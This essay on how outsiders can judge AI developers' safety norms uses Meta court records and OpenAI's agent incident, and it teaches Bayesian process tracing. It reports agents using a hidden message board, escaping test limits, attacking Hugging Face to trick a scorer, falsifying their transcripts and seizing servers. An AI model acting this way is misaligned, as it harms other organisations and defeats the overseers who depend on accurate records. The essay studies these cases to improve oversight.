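More evidence about Meta later came from a lawsuit by New Mexico's attorney general, Raúl Torrez, over the safety of children on the company's platforms. In January 2026 his office filed employees' emails and messages that it had obtained through discovery, the stage of a lawsuit in which each side must hand over relevant records.

Reuters reported that the messages showed Meta's child safety staff objecting in early 2024 to chatbot companions that could have romantic conversations involving people under 18. The head of child safety policy wrote that he did not consider one version of the product "advisable or defensible". According to a summary of a meeting that February, Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, wanted the rules to be "less restrictive than proposed". In another exchange, an employee wrote that safety staff had pushed for parental controls,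 but that the managers of the AI products had refused and attributed the decision to Zuckerberg.

The standards showed only what Meta did and didn't allow. The messages show that staff raised objections and that someone overruled at least some of them. This makes it more likely that someone senior had considered the risk, though it doesn't prove that Zuckerberg approved the passage about children.

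The filing included no messages written by Zuckerberg, so outsiders know his views only through employees' accounts. One employee reported that he wanted to block explicit conversations with younger teenagers and to stop adults from using under-18 characters for romance. Stone cited that account in Meta's defense and accused the state of choosing documents selectively.

Court filings give a selective picture of a company, because the lawyers on each side file what helps their case. If a company hands over 100,000 messages and one in a thousand sounds bad out of context, the other side can quote 100 damaging messages, whatever the company's norms are. Observers should therefore give more weight to a record of a decision, showing the options staff proposed and what the company then shipped, than to an unfortunate phrase. They should also read the company's reply, which may quote the rest of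 the conversation.

Many records never become public. In January 2026, Google and Character.AI, which makes chatbot companions, agreed to settle several lawsuits by families who blamed Character.AI's chatbots for harm to their children. A settlement usually ends discovery, and companies with the most damaging records have the most reason to settle. A lack of embarrassing court documents is therefore poor evidence that a company enforces its rules.

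### What employees can add

Employees can report whether a company follows its written rules. A former release manager might know how often testers objected and how often an executive overruled them, information the company may never have recorded in one place.

Most employees see only part of a company. Around May 26, 2026, an internal OpenAI team noticed agents using an improvised message board and getting disallowed internet access. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face that July. In its technical report on the attack, OpenAI wrote that the leaders responsible for incident response still did not know about the board in early July. A whistleblower from the internal team could truthfully have said that OpenAI knew in May, and one from incident response could truthfully have said that nobody had told them. An observer who heard only one of them would misjudge whether OpenAI ignored the behavior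 or had no rule for passing such information on.

Employees may also have motives for criticizing a company, such as resentment of a manager, a job at a rival or a belief that the whole industry is reckless. A witness who loses something by speaking is more likely to be sincere. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign an agreement not to criticize it, although he expected to lose shares worth about 85% of his family's wealth. He kept the shares in the end. The risk he took is good evidence that he believed what he said about OpenAI's approach to safety, but not that he had seen enough of the company to be right.

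That agreement also restricted what other departing employees could say. In May 2024 Vox reported that they risked losing shares they had already earned if they did not promise never to disparage OpenAI. Altman apologized for the provision and OpenAI released former employees from the promise, but until then outsiders could infer very little from their silence.

In a hypothetical case, staff speak out at 40% of companies that ignore a norm and at 5% of companies that follow it. An observer who starts out 50% confident that a company follows the norm should become 61% confident if its staff stay silent. If exit agreements reduce those shares to 5% and 1%, silence raises the observer's confidence only to 51%. Legal protection for whistleblowers can restore some of the lost information, but California's SB 53 mainly protects certain employees who report catastrophic dangers. It may not protect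 an engineer who reports that a company ignores its agents' smaller trespasses.

### When a company dismisses a safety researcher

Outsiders find it hard to judge whether a safety researcher's dismissal shows that a company doesn't want to hear about danger, though critics often take it as proof. One example is Leopold Aschenbrenner, whom OpenAI dismissed in April 2024. He said he had received a warning for sending board members a memo arguing that the company's security was too weak to stop foreign spies. He also said that OpenAI gave a leak as the reason for dismissing him, and that the leak was a planning document he had shared with three outside researchers after removing anything sensitive. OpenAI said that the concerns he had raised did not lead to his departure, and that it disagreed with many of his later claims about its work.

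Both accounts say that he shared a document outside the company and raised concerns inside it, but they differ over which mattered. The company's stated reason hardly helps to decide between them, because a company would cite the leak whether it objected to the leak itself or wanted a pretext to punish a critic.

Comparisons with other employees would help more. The leak would be a less convincing explanation for the dismissal if others had shared similar documents and kept their jobs, and a more convincing one if the company had also dismissed people who leaked but never criticized its safety work. Personnel files would also show whether managers had complained about the person before the criticism began.

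The dispute over OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers in October 2026 calls for the same comparisons. If one event led to all three dismissals, they are little more evidence of a pattern than a single dismissal would be. They can also weaken later evidence, because colleagues who believe the three were dismissed for their criticism will be slower to speak, whether or not that belief is correct.

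### Two reports on the same attack

Outside investigators can compare documents, logs and testimony, which no single employee can do. OpenAI let three investigators in after its agents broke out of a test and into Hugging Face's systems. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research published their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* on August 26, 2026, the same day as OpenAI's technical report.

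| | METR and Redwood | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Who investigated | Three researchers | OpenAI's staff, with lawyers and the security firm CrowdStrike |
| Time | Six days on site, over three visits | About five weeks, with full access |
| Period | June 26 to July 13, with nearly all the material from July 7 or later | April 20 to late July |
| Material | About 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files | Internal systems, plus a review of millions of training and test runs |
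| Use of AI to read logs | GPT-5.6 Sol did most of the analysis | Automated review; OpenAI gives few details |
| Redactions | OpenAI could remove any non-public information | OpenAI decided what to include |
| Payment | None, but about $400,000 of free computing credits | OpenAI investigated itself, with advisers retained for its lawyers |
| Left out | Earlier training, the July 19 break-in, OpenAI's response and its repairs | A separate, unfinished review of how OpenAI responds to alignment incidents |

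Press accounts slightly understated the period the outside researchers were allowed to examine. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) gave it as July 7 to 13. OpenAI had formally allowed the researchers to go back to June 26, but they saw almost nothing from the first eleven days.

METR doesn't accept payment from companies for such work. It can afford not to, having recently raised about $71 million in commitments, according to its own list of updates. It did depend on OpenAI for access. Wijk and colleagues wrote that they knew a harsh report might discourage other developers from inviting investigators, and that this affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions, but they stood by their conclusions.

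OpenAI's redactions covered, among other things, how it had trained the main model and why test machines sometimes reset. OpenAI also limited the researchers to 30 verbatim excerpts from the agents' reasoning, down from more than 100 in their private report. But the researchers secured the right to state at the top of the published version whether OpenAI had removed anything important that they couldn't describe. They wrote that it had not, so readers at least know that the main gaps are the ones they can see.

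### Findings that changed the public account

The first reports described a theft of test answers. The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test in which a model has to break into software through a specified flaw, and Hugging Face might have held the solutions. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it. About 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another had found a shared message board, and about 700 joined the attack. An AI analysis of 100 agents that joined at the busiest time found that 97 had expressed interest in the scorer and 89 in solutions or other agents' work. It classified the scorer as the main motive for about 60 and solutions for about 30. The researchers did not have time to check these labels carefully.

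OpenAI's own report still describes the attack as an attempt to find or steal solutions. Whether the agents were trying to steal answers or deceive their graders affects how one judges the repairs, because better protection for the answers would deal with theft but wouldn't stop agents from trying to deceive whoever grades them.

The two reports also seem to conflict on whether agents altered the logs. OpenAI wrote that none of the tampering it observed "affected the logs that our graders or monitors ultimately see". Wijk and colleagues found at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of those they had, in which an agent had made a false result appear in the record of its actions. All the cases they found were small tests. Both statements could be true if OpenAI's graders and monitors read a different log from the one OpenAI gave the researchers. But the researchers did not see OpenAI's report before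 publication, and checking it was not part of their task.

The most useful evidence about OpenAI's norms came from OpenAI. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) described several signals that the company missed or failed to act on. After the team's observation in May, a security tool raised an alert on June 27. Staff traced the alert to agents in an ExploitGym run that were using a software server called Artifactory to exchange messages and reach other parts of the network. The staff on call advised that nobody needed to stop the run.

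They gave that advice when no journalist or politician was watching, so it is far better evidence of the rule in force than anything OpenAI did in August. To use invented numbers, suppose that 15% of developers with a firm rule to stop agents that leave their permitted area would still have let the run continue, through a misjudgment, and that 70% of developers without the rule would have done so. The likelihood ratio is then about 0.21, which lowers the probability that OpenAI had such a rule from 50% to 18%.

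On July 5, after Artifactory crashed, staff discovered that agents had gained administrator control of it. OpenAI took the server offline, removed the shared password, blocked the routes the agents had used and told the software's maker about the flaw. It resumed the tests on July 7, and within about a day agents had reached the internet again by another route. OpenAI had repaired the environment but had not changed the agents' tendency to attack it, much as Replit did when it separated its databases. This response is also more consistent with a norm that the environment must contain the agent than with a norm that the agent must respect its limits.

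OpenAI also found that training had sometimes rewarded the behavior. In one exercise, an agent had to recreate a program it could not see. It broke into the place where the original was stored, copied it and received a high score. OpenAI said this kind of probing became more common during one of the training runs that contributed to the main model. Its training scores therefore favored some conduct that its rules prohibited. OpenAI didn't intend this, so it would be wrong to infer from the scores that the company wanted agents to break in.

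All of this would probably have stayed private if the agents had attacked only OpenAI. *Anthropic isn’t talking in that much detail in public*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, calls the attack on Hugging Face "highly fortunate" for that reason. Other developers may have similar alerts in their files. If so, their public records look better only because their agents happened not to attack another company.

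OpenAI has since written a stricter rule. When its monitors raise a severe alert and the staff on duty can't establish within 30 minutes that it is false, they are expected to pause the activity. OpenAI also says its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach. The new rule addresses what went wrong on June 27 more directly, because staff did get an alert in June and let the run continue. An investigator could check whether staff follow the rule by comparing the times of alerts and pauses.

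### What the inquiry could not settle

The researchers' account depended heavily on how much data they had. OpenAI had planned a single two-day visit, during which the set of transcripts it gave them grew from about 80 to about 285. When they searched those transcripts for the agents that had written 15 messages about the attack, they found only three. OpenAI repeated the check with a larger sample and estimated that the set covered about 30% of the relevant activity. It then invited them back for a third visit and gave them a much fuller set, in which they traced 93 of 100 random messages to the exact action that produced them and linked six more to an agent.

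The investigators learned only on the third visit that agents had falsified parts of their transcripts. An earlier search for deception had missed this. If the inquiry had ended as planned, the independent experts' report would have omitted one of its most important findings. This is a reason to treat any short investigation's failure to find something as weak evidence, even when the investigators are good. OpenAI extended the visits and handed over data that made the report more damaging, which counts in its favor.

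Many of the transcripts ran to millions of tokens (short pieces of text, often parts of words), too long for anyone to read by hand. The researchers gave most of the work to GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had supplied about 5% of the agents involved. It made mistakes and often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about. When one agent submitted malicious code to Hugging Face under an innocent description, the summary didn't make clear that this was deceptive. In a New York Times report that The Indian Express reprinted, Wijk described the AI analysis as above all "very credulous". The researchers did not catch the model lying, but they weren't confident that they would have noticed if it had lied.

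Under OpenAI's terms, the three also could not establish how the behavior had arisen in training, whether it belonged to a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, or whether the planned repairs would work. They could not run the research model that accounted for about 95% of the agents, because OpenAI had cut off access to it. This was a sensible precaution, since the model had just attacked another company, but it prevented anyone from trying to reproduce the attack.

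The excluded period also included a serious incident on July 19, when agents gained control of a cluster of OpenAI's own computers and obtained keys to several of its cloud services. Some of the agents ran on a different internal model from the same family as OpenAI's next release. The public has only OpenAI's description of this break-in, although Buck Shlegeris, Redwood's chief executive, argued in the New York Times report that it was probably more important than the attack on Hugging Face for judging how severe the problem was and whether OpenAI was fixing it.

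The inquiry's biggest gap for anyone studying OpenAI's norms is that it examined the agents' decisions and not the company's. Its seven questions covered which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did and why. One question, which OpenAI had requested, was whether the test itself had encouraged the misbehavior. None of the seven covered who decided on June 27 that the run could continue, what that person knew, or whether a written rule applied. The only account of that decision comes from OpenAI, which has not published the records behind it.

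### Root-cause investigations and the example of air accidents

On July 28, the day before its agreement with OpenAI, METR described what a fuller inquiry would need. It proposed that developers log such incidents systematically and that independent researchers lead, or at least thoroughly review, investigations of the worst ones. According to The Decoder, investigators would first establish what the agents did, how their reasoning developed, whether they deceived people and whether they would have gone further. They would then look for the cause, for example by asking whether particular training runs had reinforced the behavior and whether the developer's remedies would address that cause. METR expected this to take weeks or months.

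| Access that METR proposed | Access in the August inquiry |
|---|---|
| Run all the models involved and try to reproduce the behavior | GPT-5.6 Sol only |
| Complete transcripts or the original test environments | Nearly complete transcripts, by the third visit |
| Interviews with staff | Nine researchers |
| Searches of the training data for similar incidents | None |
| Retraining without some of the data, to see what changes | None |

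Critics wanted the company to have less control over outside investigations. *The report into OpenAI’s escaping models reveals a deeper problem* (Jackson and Ford, 2026) credited OpenAI with inviting outsiders but objected that the company had chosen both the investigators and what they saw. Cotra herself wrote that the public shouldn't have to rely on companies to volunteer. A commenter on LessWrong's copy of the researchers' report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning*, asked for "NTSB-level access and editorial independence".

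The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates air accidents in the United States. It doesn't regulate airlines, but it can compel companies to hand over evidence. Manufacturers and airlines help it gather facts because they know the equipment, but they take no part in its analysis and can't edit its conclusions. American law prevents people who sue for damages from using those conclusions as evidence, which makes companies somewhat less afraid of cooperating.

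The National Transportation Safety Board has already investigated one AI developer. In March 2018, a self-driving test car operated by Uber killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, in Tempe, Arizona. The board named the safety driver's distraction by her phone as the probable cause. A company statement could have stopped there, but the board also found that Uber had assessed its risks inadequately and supervised its drivers poorly, which it attributed to an inadequate safety culture. It found that Uber had cut the crew from two people to one some months earlier, and that the car was designed to delay emergency braking for a second after the system detected a danger. These findings concern the norms Uber followed in practice, and they came from an investigator it did not choose.

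Developers can object that their models are trade secrets. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist of the AI Now Institute, a policy research group, answered in the New York Times report that investigators get access to nuclear and aircraft systems, whose makers also care about their intellectual property. A stronger objection is that investigations are slow. The board took 20 months to investigate the Uber crash, and in that time an AI developer would have replaced the model several times. A preliminary report within weeks, which the board usually issues after air accidents, would help with urgent repairs. A slow inquiry could still help an observer of norms, because a company's habits about who may stop a test can outlast many models.

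The comparison also fails for the records. A flight recorder can survive a crash, and the aircraft isn't expected to alter it, but OpenAI's agents worked hard to falsify their records. METR argued in an October post that developers should protect the tools that record agents' behavior as critical security infrastructure. Without that protection, even an investigator with full legal powers could collect false evidence.

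### Assessors who stay inside

A standing arrangement could avoid some of the problems of a rushed visit. In September 2026 Anthropic committed to embedding outside evaluators in the company, and Altman pledged that OpenAI would match this. In November OpenAI followed up by reaching agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire (a company that studies models' internal workings) and Transluce (a nonprofit that builds tools for examining how AI systems behave).

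The agreements make the pledge more credible because named organizations can now complain if OpenAI shuts them out. OpenAI isn't equally committed under all of them, since its agreement with METR was still preliminary. METR had already done a short embedded review at Anthropic, where it spent three weeks testing the company's internal monitoring before reporting in March.

The term that matters most for inferring norms bars Apollo from publishing employees' statements without independent confirmation or OpenAI's attestation. Suppose an engineer told Apollo that on-call staff routinely let suspicious runs continue. Apollo could look for the pattern in the alert logs and publish what it found. But if the engineer described a manager's spoken instruction to ignore the 30-minute rule, there might be no log of it, and the public would learn about it only if OpenAI confirmed it.

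The restriction has a legitimate purpose, since employees can be mistaken and may talk more freely if their remarks won't be published. But it means embedded assessors will be better at establishing what OpenAI's systems recorded than what its managers said. Their reports will also need a statement like the one METR and Redwood published in August, so that readers can tell whether the company removed anything important.

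Under Altman's pledge, OpenAI still chooses the assessors and sets the terms of their access. An assessor who wants to return has a reason to stay on good terms with the company, as METR acknowledged about its own work. Having four assessors with separate agreements reduces that problem a little, because OpenAI would find it harder to drop all four than one, and each could notice what another had missed. They would provide a better check on OpenAI's norms if at least one could examine an incident that OpenAI had not selected, including the alerts its staff had dismissed.

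## How to combine the evidence, and how much is enough

An observer who has a company's reports, an outside inquiry and a few expensive decisions still has to judge what they show together. Social scientists face the same task when they try to explain a single war or tax reform, and they use a method called *process tracing*. They list rival explanations for the case, ask what evidence each would have left behind, and look for that evidence.

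### Four tests for a piece of evidence

Van Evera's *Guide to Methods for Students of Political Science* (2016, first published in 1997) describes four tests, and Collier's *Understanding process tracing* (2011) includes exercises on them. Each test corresponds to a different pattern of likelihood ratios. The table applies the tests to the explanation that a developer forbids its agents to exceed their limits, using invented percentages.

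| Test | Example | Probability with the norm | Probability without it | Ratio if found | Ratio if absent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straw in the wind | The developer announces extra training for its agents | 60% | 45% | 1.3 | 0.73 |
| Hoop | The agent's instructions state the limit it broke | 98% | 60% | 1.6 | 0.05 |
| Smoking gun | An email from before the incident shows managers scrapping a high-scoring agent because it exceeded its limits | 20% | 1% | 20 | 0.81 |
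| Doubly decisive | Complete records, held by an outsider, show that staff acted on every breach | 95% | 2% | 48 | 0.05 |

A straw-in-the-wind test slightly raises or lowers confidence in an explanation, while a hoop test is one the explanation must pass to remain plausible. Checking a developer's instructions to its agents is a hoop test for whether the developer has a norm against something. A developer that forbids something will nearly always tell its agents so, and the absence of such instructions therefore almost rules out the norm. Finding them proves little, because many developers write limits into instructions and never check whether agents follow them.

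In a smoking-gun test, by contrast, finding the email would be strong evidence of the norm. Not finding it would be only weak evidence against the norm, because most developers with the norm never wrote such an email or never made it public. Doubly decisive evidence settles the question whether or not it is found, but BetterEvaluation, a website on evaluation methods, notes that evaluators rarely have such evidence.

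Most real evidence falls somewhere between these types, so Fairfield and Charman (2017), in *Explicit Bayesian Analysis for Process Tracing*, prefer to estimate the ratios directly. Fairfield had used the four tests in an earlier study of how governments tax economic elites. She and Charman reworked that study by asking how much more likely each piece of evidence was under one explanation than under its rival.

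### Counting origins instead of reports

Observers can multiply likelihood ratios only if they allow for what they already know. For two pieces of evidence, E₁ and E₂, the combined ratio is

[P(E₁ | N) / P(E₁ | not N)] × [P(E₂ | N, E₁) / P(E₂ | not N, E₁)]

The second bracket measures how strongly E₂ supports the norm once E₁ is known. Suppose a company makes three statements, each with a ratio of 1.5. If they are independent, the combined ratio is 1.5³, or about 3.4, and a 50% belief that the company has the norm rises to 77%. But if the second and third statements merely repeat the first, the company, having made the first, would make them whether or not it had the norm, so their ratios are 1 and the belief rises only to 60%.

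OpenAI published a blog post, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), alongside its technical report on the attack, and Axios and Fortune covered the report the same day. These four documents agree about the warning signs OpenAI missed, but that information came from OpenAI in all four. If OpenAI had misdated an alert, all four would probably contain the mistake.

It helps to check whether an item would look different if its supposed source were wrong. A newspaper story that paraphrases a company's report would repeat the report's errors, but a story based on an interview with an engineer who was on duty might not.

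Two sources can also depend on each other. OpenAI's blog post explains that many agents kept attacking Hugging Face after they had found the right answer, because they believed a grader would check how they had reached it. Wijk and colleagues, the outside investigators from METR and Redwood, found much the same. But they write that OpenAI's report drew partly on their investigation, and they worked from transcripts that OpenAI supplied. The agreement between the two accounts is therefore weaker evidence than two independent findings would be.

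OpenAI controlled the data and scope of the outside report, but outsiders did the analysis and published findings that embarrassed the company. The report is therefore partly independent, although a commenter on LessWrong's copy, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning*, concluded that it can't be called independent "in any sense" because OpenAI could redact it and refuse future access. An observer should discount the report heavily on questions OpenAI excluded and much less on what the transcripts contain.

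### A worked assessment of OpenAI

The method can be tried on the claim that, under OpenAI's operative norm, an agent must stay within its authorized scope even when leaving it would raise its score.

The claim needs a date, because OpenAI may have changed its norm after the attack. What staff did in June and early July is evidence of the norm in force when the attack began, while the pauses and the shelved release are evidence of the norm in force by October. Multiplying all the evidence together would mean assuming that the company followed one norm all year.

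All the percentages below are illustrations. Another observer could reasonably choose different ones.

| Evidence | Test | Origin | With the norm / without it | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Norm in early July** | | | | |
| Instructions limited agents to one permitted method | Hoop, passed | Outside inquiry, using OpenAI's transcripts | 98% / 60% | 1.63 |
| Scoring ignored or rewarded out-of-bounds methods | Straw in the wind, against | OpenAI | 40% / 80% | 0.5 |
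| On-call staff let the run continue on June 27 | Loose hoop, failed | OpenAI | 30% / 75% | 0.4 |
| OpenAI restarted the tests after repairing the server | Straw in the wind, against | OpenAI | 60% / 75% | 0.8 |
| **Norm by October** | | | | |
| Report and post announced training to keep agents in scope | Straw in the wind | OpenAI, counted once | 90% / 65% | 1.38 |
| OpenAI paused some training | Straw in the wind, because of outside pressure | OpenAI | 70% / 50% | 1.4 |
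| OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra | Straw in the wind, because of outside pressure | Press report about internal tests | 40% / 30% | 1.33 |

The outside inquiry provides the only evidence in OpenAI's favor from before the attack. Wijk and colleagues found that each agent was instructed to use only a specified vulnerability and warned that it would fail if it used another approach. The inquiry adds little else here because it did not cover OpenAI's own decisions.

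The scoring did not enforce those instructions. OpenAI's version of the grader did not check an agent's method, so an agent could have earned full marks by submitting a reverse-engineered answer. Training had also rewarded break-ins. Besides the copied program, OpenAI describes an agent that took full control of its machine to change the time shown on a social media post. Both failures probably happened because the graders checked only the result, not how the agent reached it, so they share one row and one ratio.

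The ratio for June 27 is closer to 1 than the 0.21 given earlier for that decision, because the earlier ratio concerned a firm rule for staff to stop runs. A developer could have a rule for its agents and still have nobody on duty who knew when to enforce it.

If we start from 50%, the four early items give odds of 1.63 × 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.8, or about 0.26, which is a 21% probability that OpenAI had the norm when the attack began.

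To update this probability to October, an observer has to estimate how often a developer adopts such a norm after a scandal. If 40% of developers without the norm would adopt it and none with it would drop it, the probability before any later evidence is 0.21 + 0.79 × 0.4, or 52%. The three later items have a combined ratio of 2.6 and raise it to 74%.

### How far the answer moves

| Change to the assumptions | Probability of the norm by October |
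|---|---|
| None | 74% |
| The observer starts at 30%, not 50% | 69% |
| Only 20% of developers adopt the norm after a scandal | 60% |
| Pressure fully explains the pauses and the shelved release | 60% |
| Both of the previous two changes | 44% |
| 60% of developers with the norm would shelve the model, not 40% | 81% |
| OpenAI shelved the model under no pressure (ratio 4) | 90% |

The conclusion depends a good deal on the observer's guess about how often scandals change companies, which nobody has measured. The other large uncertainty is whether OpenAI would have shelved the model anyway. The observer's opinion of OpenAI before the attack hardly affects the conclusion.

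Rival explanations don't always exclude each other, as later work recommended in Collier's *2019 Addendum* to his article points out. OpenAI could hold the norm and also be under pressure from the threat of lawsuits. The right comparison is therefore between developers with and without the norm, all of them under pressure. Pressure probably makes developers with the norm more likely to shelve a model too, which is why the table includes the 60% case.

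The pauses are also confounded because OpenAI wrote that it was strengthening its safeguards in response to the attack and, separately, to the capabilities of its next model, Astra. It also said that holding back its largest planned training run and doing the related work had come "at significant cost". That makes the pauses more than talk, but a company could make the same sacrifice because it feared what other people could do with Astra.

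Double counting would distort the estimate as much as any bad guess. If an observer treated OpenAI's report, its post and the two news stories as four independent announcements, the estimate would rise from 74% to 88% even though the observer had no new information.

The norm may also apply only in some settings. OpenAI says the standing instructions for Codex, its coding agent, encourage it to stay within bounds. In the company's preliminary experiments, its production setup reduced agents' tendency to compromise infrastructure more than a hundredfold. The tests that led to the attack ran without that setup, so OpenAI may have had the norm for agents it sold but not for agents it was testing. The 21% estimate is for research, and a customer using Codex that summer would have needed further evidence before applying it to the product.

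### The missing evidence that would count most

Two kinds of record would help more than another statement or another pause.

One is the log of severe alerts since August and what staff did about each. An outside assessor could sample the alerts, including some from promising runs that no journalist had heard of, and check whether staff followed OpenAI's new 30-minute rule for pausing. Suppose consistent pauses would turn up at 60% of developers with the norm and 10% of those without it. Finding them would raise the probability that OpenAI has the norm from 74% to 94%. If the sample instead showed routine exceptions, and these would turn up at 10% of developers with the norm and 60% of those without it, the probability would fall to 32%.

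The other is the scoring itself. OpenAI says it is expanding graders that assess how an agent completed a task and reward it for stopping safely when the task is impossible. Assessors could compare scores from real runs to check whether an agent that stops and reports an impossible task now scores higher than one that breaks out and gets the answer. OpenAI found that 198 of the 898 tasks in the test behind the attack had never been solved by any of its models, so it should have plenty of examples.

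### Three conclusions and what each requires

People who say that a developer "takes this seriously" may mean that it disliked this outcome, that it has a general rule, or that it enforces that rule even when doing so hurts its interests. Each claim requires more evidence than the one before.

| Conclusion | Minimum corroboration | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| The developer disapproved of this outcome | One action against the outcome that an outsider has confirmed | Internal records showing that managers wanted or approved the outcome |
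| It has a general rule | An authenticated rule that predates the incident or applies beyond it, plus consistent handling of at least two different cases, one of them obscure | An approved document that permits the same conduct elsewhere, or similar cases that staff treated as acceptable |
| It enforces the rule when that is costly | A sample of costly decisions, chosen by an outsider and made without public pressure, in which staff followed the rule | A pattern of exceptions when money, deadlines or scores were at stake, or a senior decision to overrule the rule |

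OpenAI clearly meets the standard for disapproval. It contacted Hugging Face, which confirmed that it had already replaced two of the stolen credentials OpenAI had found. OpenAI also stopped all training and use of the main model involved. But disapproving was easy in this case, since by OpenAI's own account the attack did not improve the agents' scores.

The evidence for a general rule is incomplete. OpenAI has told its agents to stay within limits, both in its product and in the test, but the handling of the June alert doesn't fit a rule that covers research. The 74% in the worked example is an estimate for the general rule, and the evidence lacks the consistent, obscure cases needed to meet the standard.

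The evidence doesn't meet the standard for concluding that OpenAI would make a real sacrifice to enforce a general rule. The shelved release is the best candidate, but OpenAI shelved it while lawmakers and reporters were watching. This conclusion must also be less probable than the conclusion that OpenAI has the rule, because a developer can't enforce a rule it doesn't have. If the probability that OpenAI has the rule is 74%, and 60% of developers with the rule would make a real sacrifice to enforce it, the probability that OpenAI would do so is 44%.

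Staff make mistakes, so a single exception doesn't refute the claim that a developer enforces its norms even when doing so hurts its interests. A handful of good decisions is also too little evidence to establish that claim. Even if staff handled 30 randomly chosen alerts correctly, by the rule of three they could still be making exceptions in about 10% of cases.

How much probability is enough depends on what somebody plans to do with the conclusion. A customer who trusts the developer gains G if the norm is real and loses L if it isn't. Trusting pays if the probability p satisfies

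p > L / (L + G)

A company that would save $10,000 by letting an agent work unattended, and lose $90,000 if the agent left its scope, needs a probability above 90% that the developer enforces a norm against leaving scope. If the possible loss were also $10,000, the probability would only need to be above 50%. An estimate of 74% justifies the risk only when the loss is less than about 2.8 times the gain. This calculation can overstate the risk, because an agent may stay in scope without the norm, and it can understate the risk, because an agent may break a rule its developer enforces.

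### Whether the numbers give false precision

Nobody can look up what share of developers who lack the norm would shelve a model under pressure, so a result of 74% can seem more scientific than the guesses behind it. Fairfield and Charman concede that such probabilities "cannot be unambiguously specified", but they defend the explicit method as a way to find out where people disagree and to train intuition.

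The OpenAI example supports that defense. An observer who says 60% and one who says 90% might argue for hours about whether the company is sincere. By comparing their numbers, they could find that they disagree only about whether OpenAI would have shelved the model without outside pressure. They would then know to ask for the internal memo on that decision, and could agree in advance how much it should change their estimates.

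Someone who calls a pause "strong evidence" without giving numbers has still made a judgment about what other developers would have done, but readers can't see it. If the writer states two percentages, readers can object to either one. The same logic works without explicit numbers. *A Seminal Achievement* (Bennett, 2022), a review of Fairfield and Charman's later book, recommends it even to readers who prefer to reason informally.

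The objection does rule out some uses of the numbers. An observer should report a range, such as 44% to 90%, rather than a single precise figure. If reasonable assumptions give answers both above and below the threshold for a decision, the evidence doesn't settle that decision. The calculation also leaves out any explanation the observer didn't think of. If OpenAI shelved its model mainly because it was too expensive to run, the ratios above would not show it.

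### Whether demanding corroboration rewards secrecy

OpenAI itself published the facts that lowered its score the most. In the worked example, those facts reduced the score from 50% to 21%, while a rival that published nothing would seem to stay at 50%. Companies that noticed this would learn to publish less.

OpenAI's disclosures are also evidence about its rivals. If an examined company turns out to have let a suspicious run continue, an observer should become less confident that unexamined companies would have stopped theirs. The starting probability that a secretive rival would have stopped such a run might fall from 50% to 35%.

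Silence can also be evidence. Collier teaches the four tests through "Silver Blaze", a Sherlock Holmes story, according to MandE NEWS's *One book and two papers on process tracing methods*. In the story, a racehorse disappears from its stable at night and the watchdog does not bark. Holmes infers that the dog knew the visitor. The inference works because the dog was there, was able to bark, and would have barked at a stranger. Holmes could not have drawn it from the dog's silence if the dog had been drugged.

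For a developer, silence about a norm is informative when four conditions hold:

- It knows the answer.
- It could reveal the answer without exposing secrets or inviting a lawsuit.
- A good answer would help it.
- Somebody has asked, so it can't simply have overlooked the matter.

The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom showed in 1981 that this reasoning can reveal even what a party chooses to withhold. Suppose outsiders know that three developers paused after 95%, 70% and 40% of their severe alerts, but not which developer has which figure, and each developer can prove its own at no cost. If all three stay silent, outsiders assume the average of about 68% for each, so the developer with 95% gains by speaking. Outsiders then assume an average of 55% for the other two, so the one with 70% speaks as well. Only the worst developer has no reason to reveal its figure, and outsiders can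 infer from its silence that the figure is 40%.

In practice the reasoning stops earlier, because disclosure has drawbacks for the developer and outsiders often can't verify the figure. Suppose an observer asks the secretive rival what share of its severe alerts led to a pause, and it declines to answer. If 20% of developers with the norm would decline and 70% of those without it would, the likelihood ratio is 0.29, and the probability that the rival has the norm falls from 35% to 13%, below OpenAI's 21%. If the rival is in a lawsuit, the shares that would decline might be 60% and 80%. The ratio is then 0.75 and the probability falls only to 29%, still above OpenAI's. So the objection still partly holds whenever a developer has a good excuse for saying nothing.

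Observers can make a refusal harder to excuse by asking for less information. For example, a developer that can't publish its alerts could let an assessor confirm what share of them led to a pause, without revealing details of any incident. Observers should also ask every developer the same question, since a refusal is more informative when competitors in the same legal position have answered.

Sometimes a developer gives no figures on breaches because it has none. OpenAI was not running its monitors of agents' reasoning on the tests that led to the attack, so in early July it could not have said how often agents in those tests planned to leave their scope. A developer can't consistently enforce a limit if it has no way of noticing breaches, so even an honest "we have no figures" is evidence against the developer enforcing the limit when that requires sacrifices.
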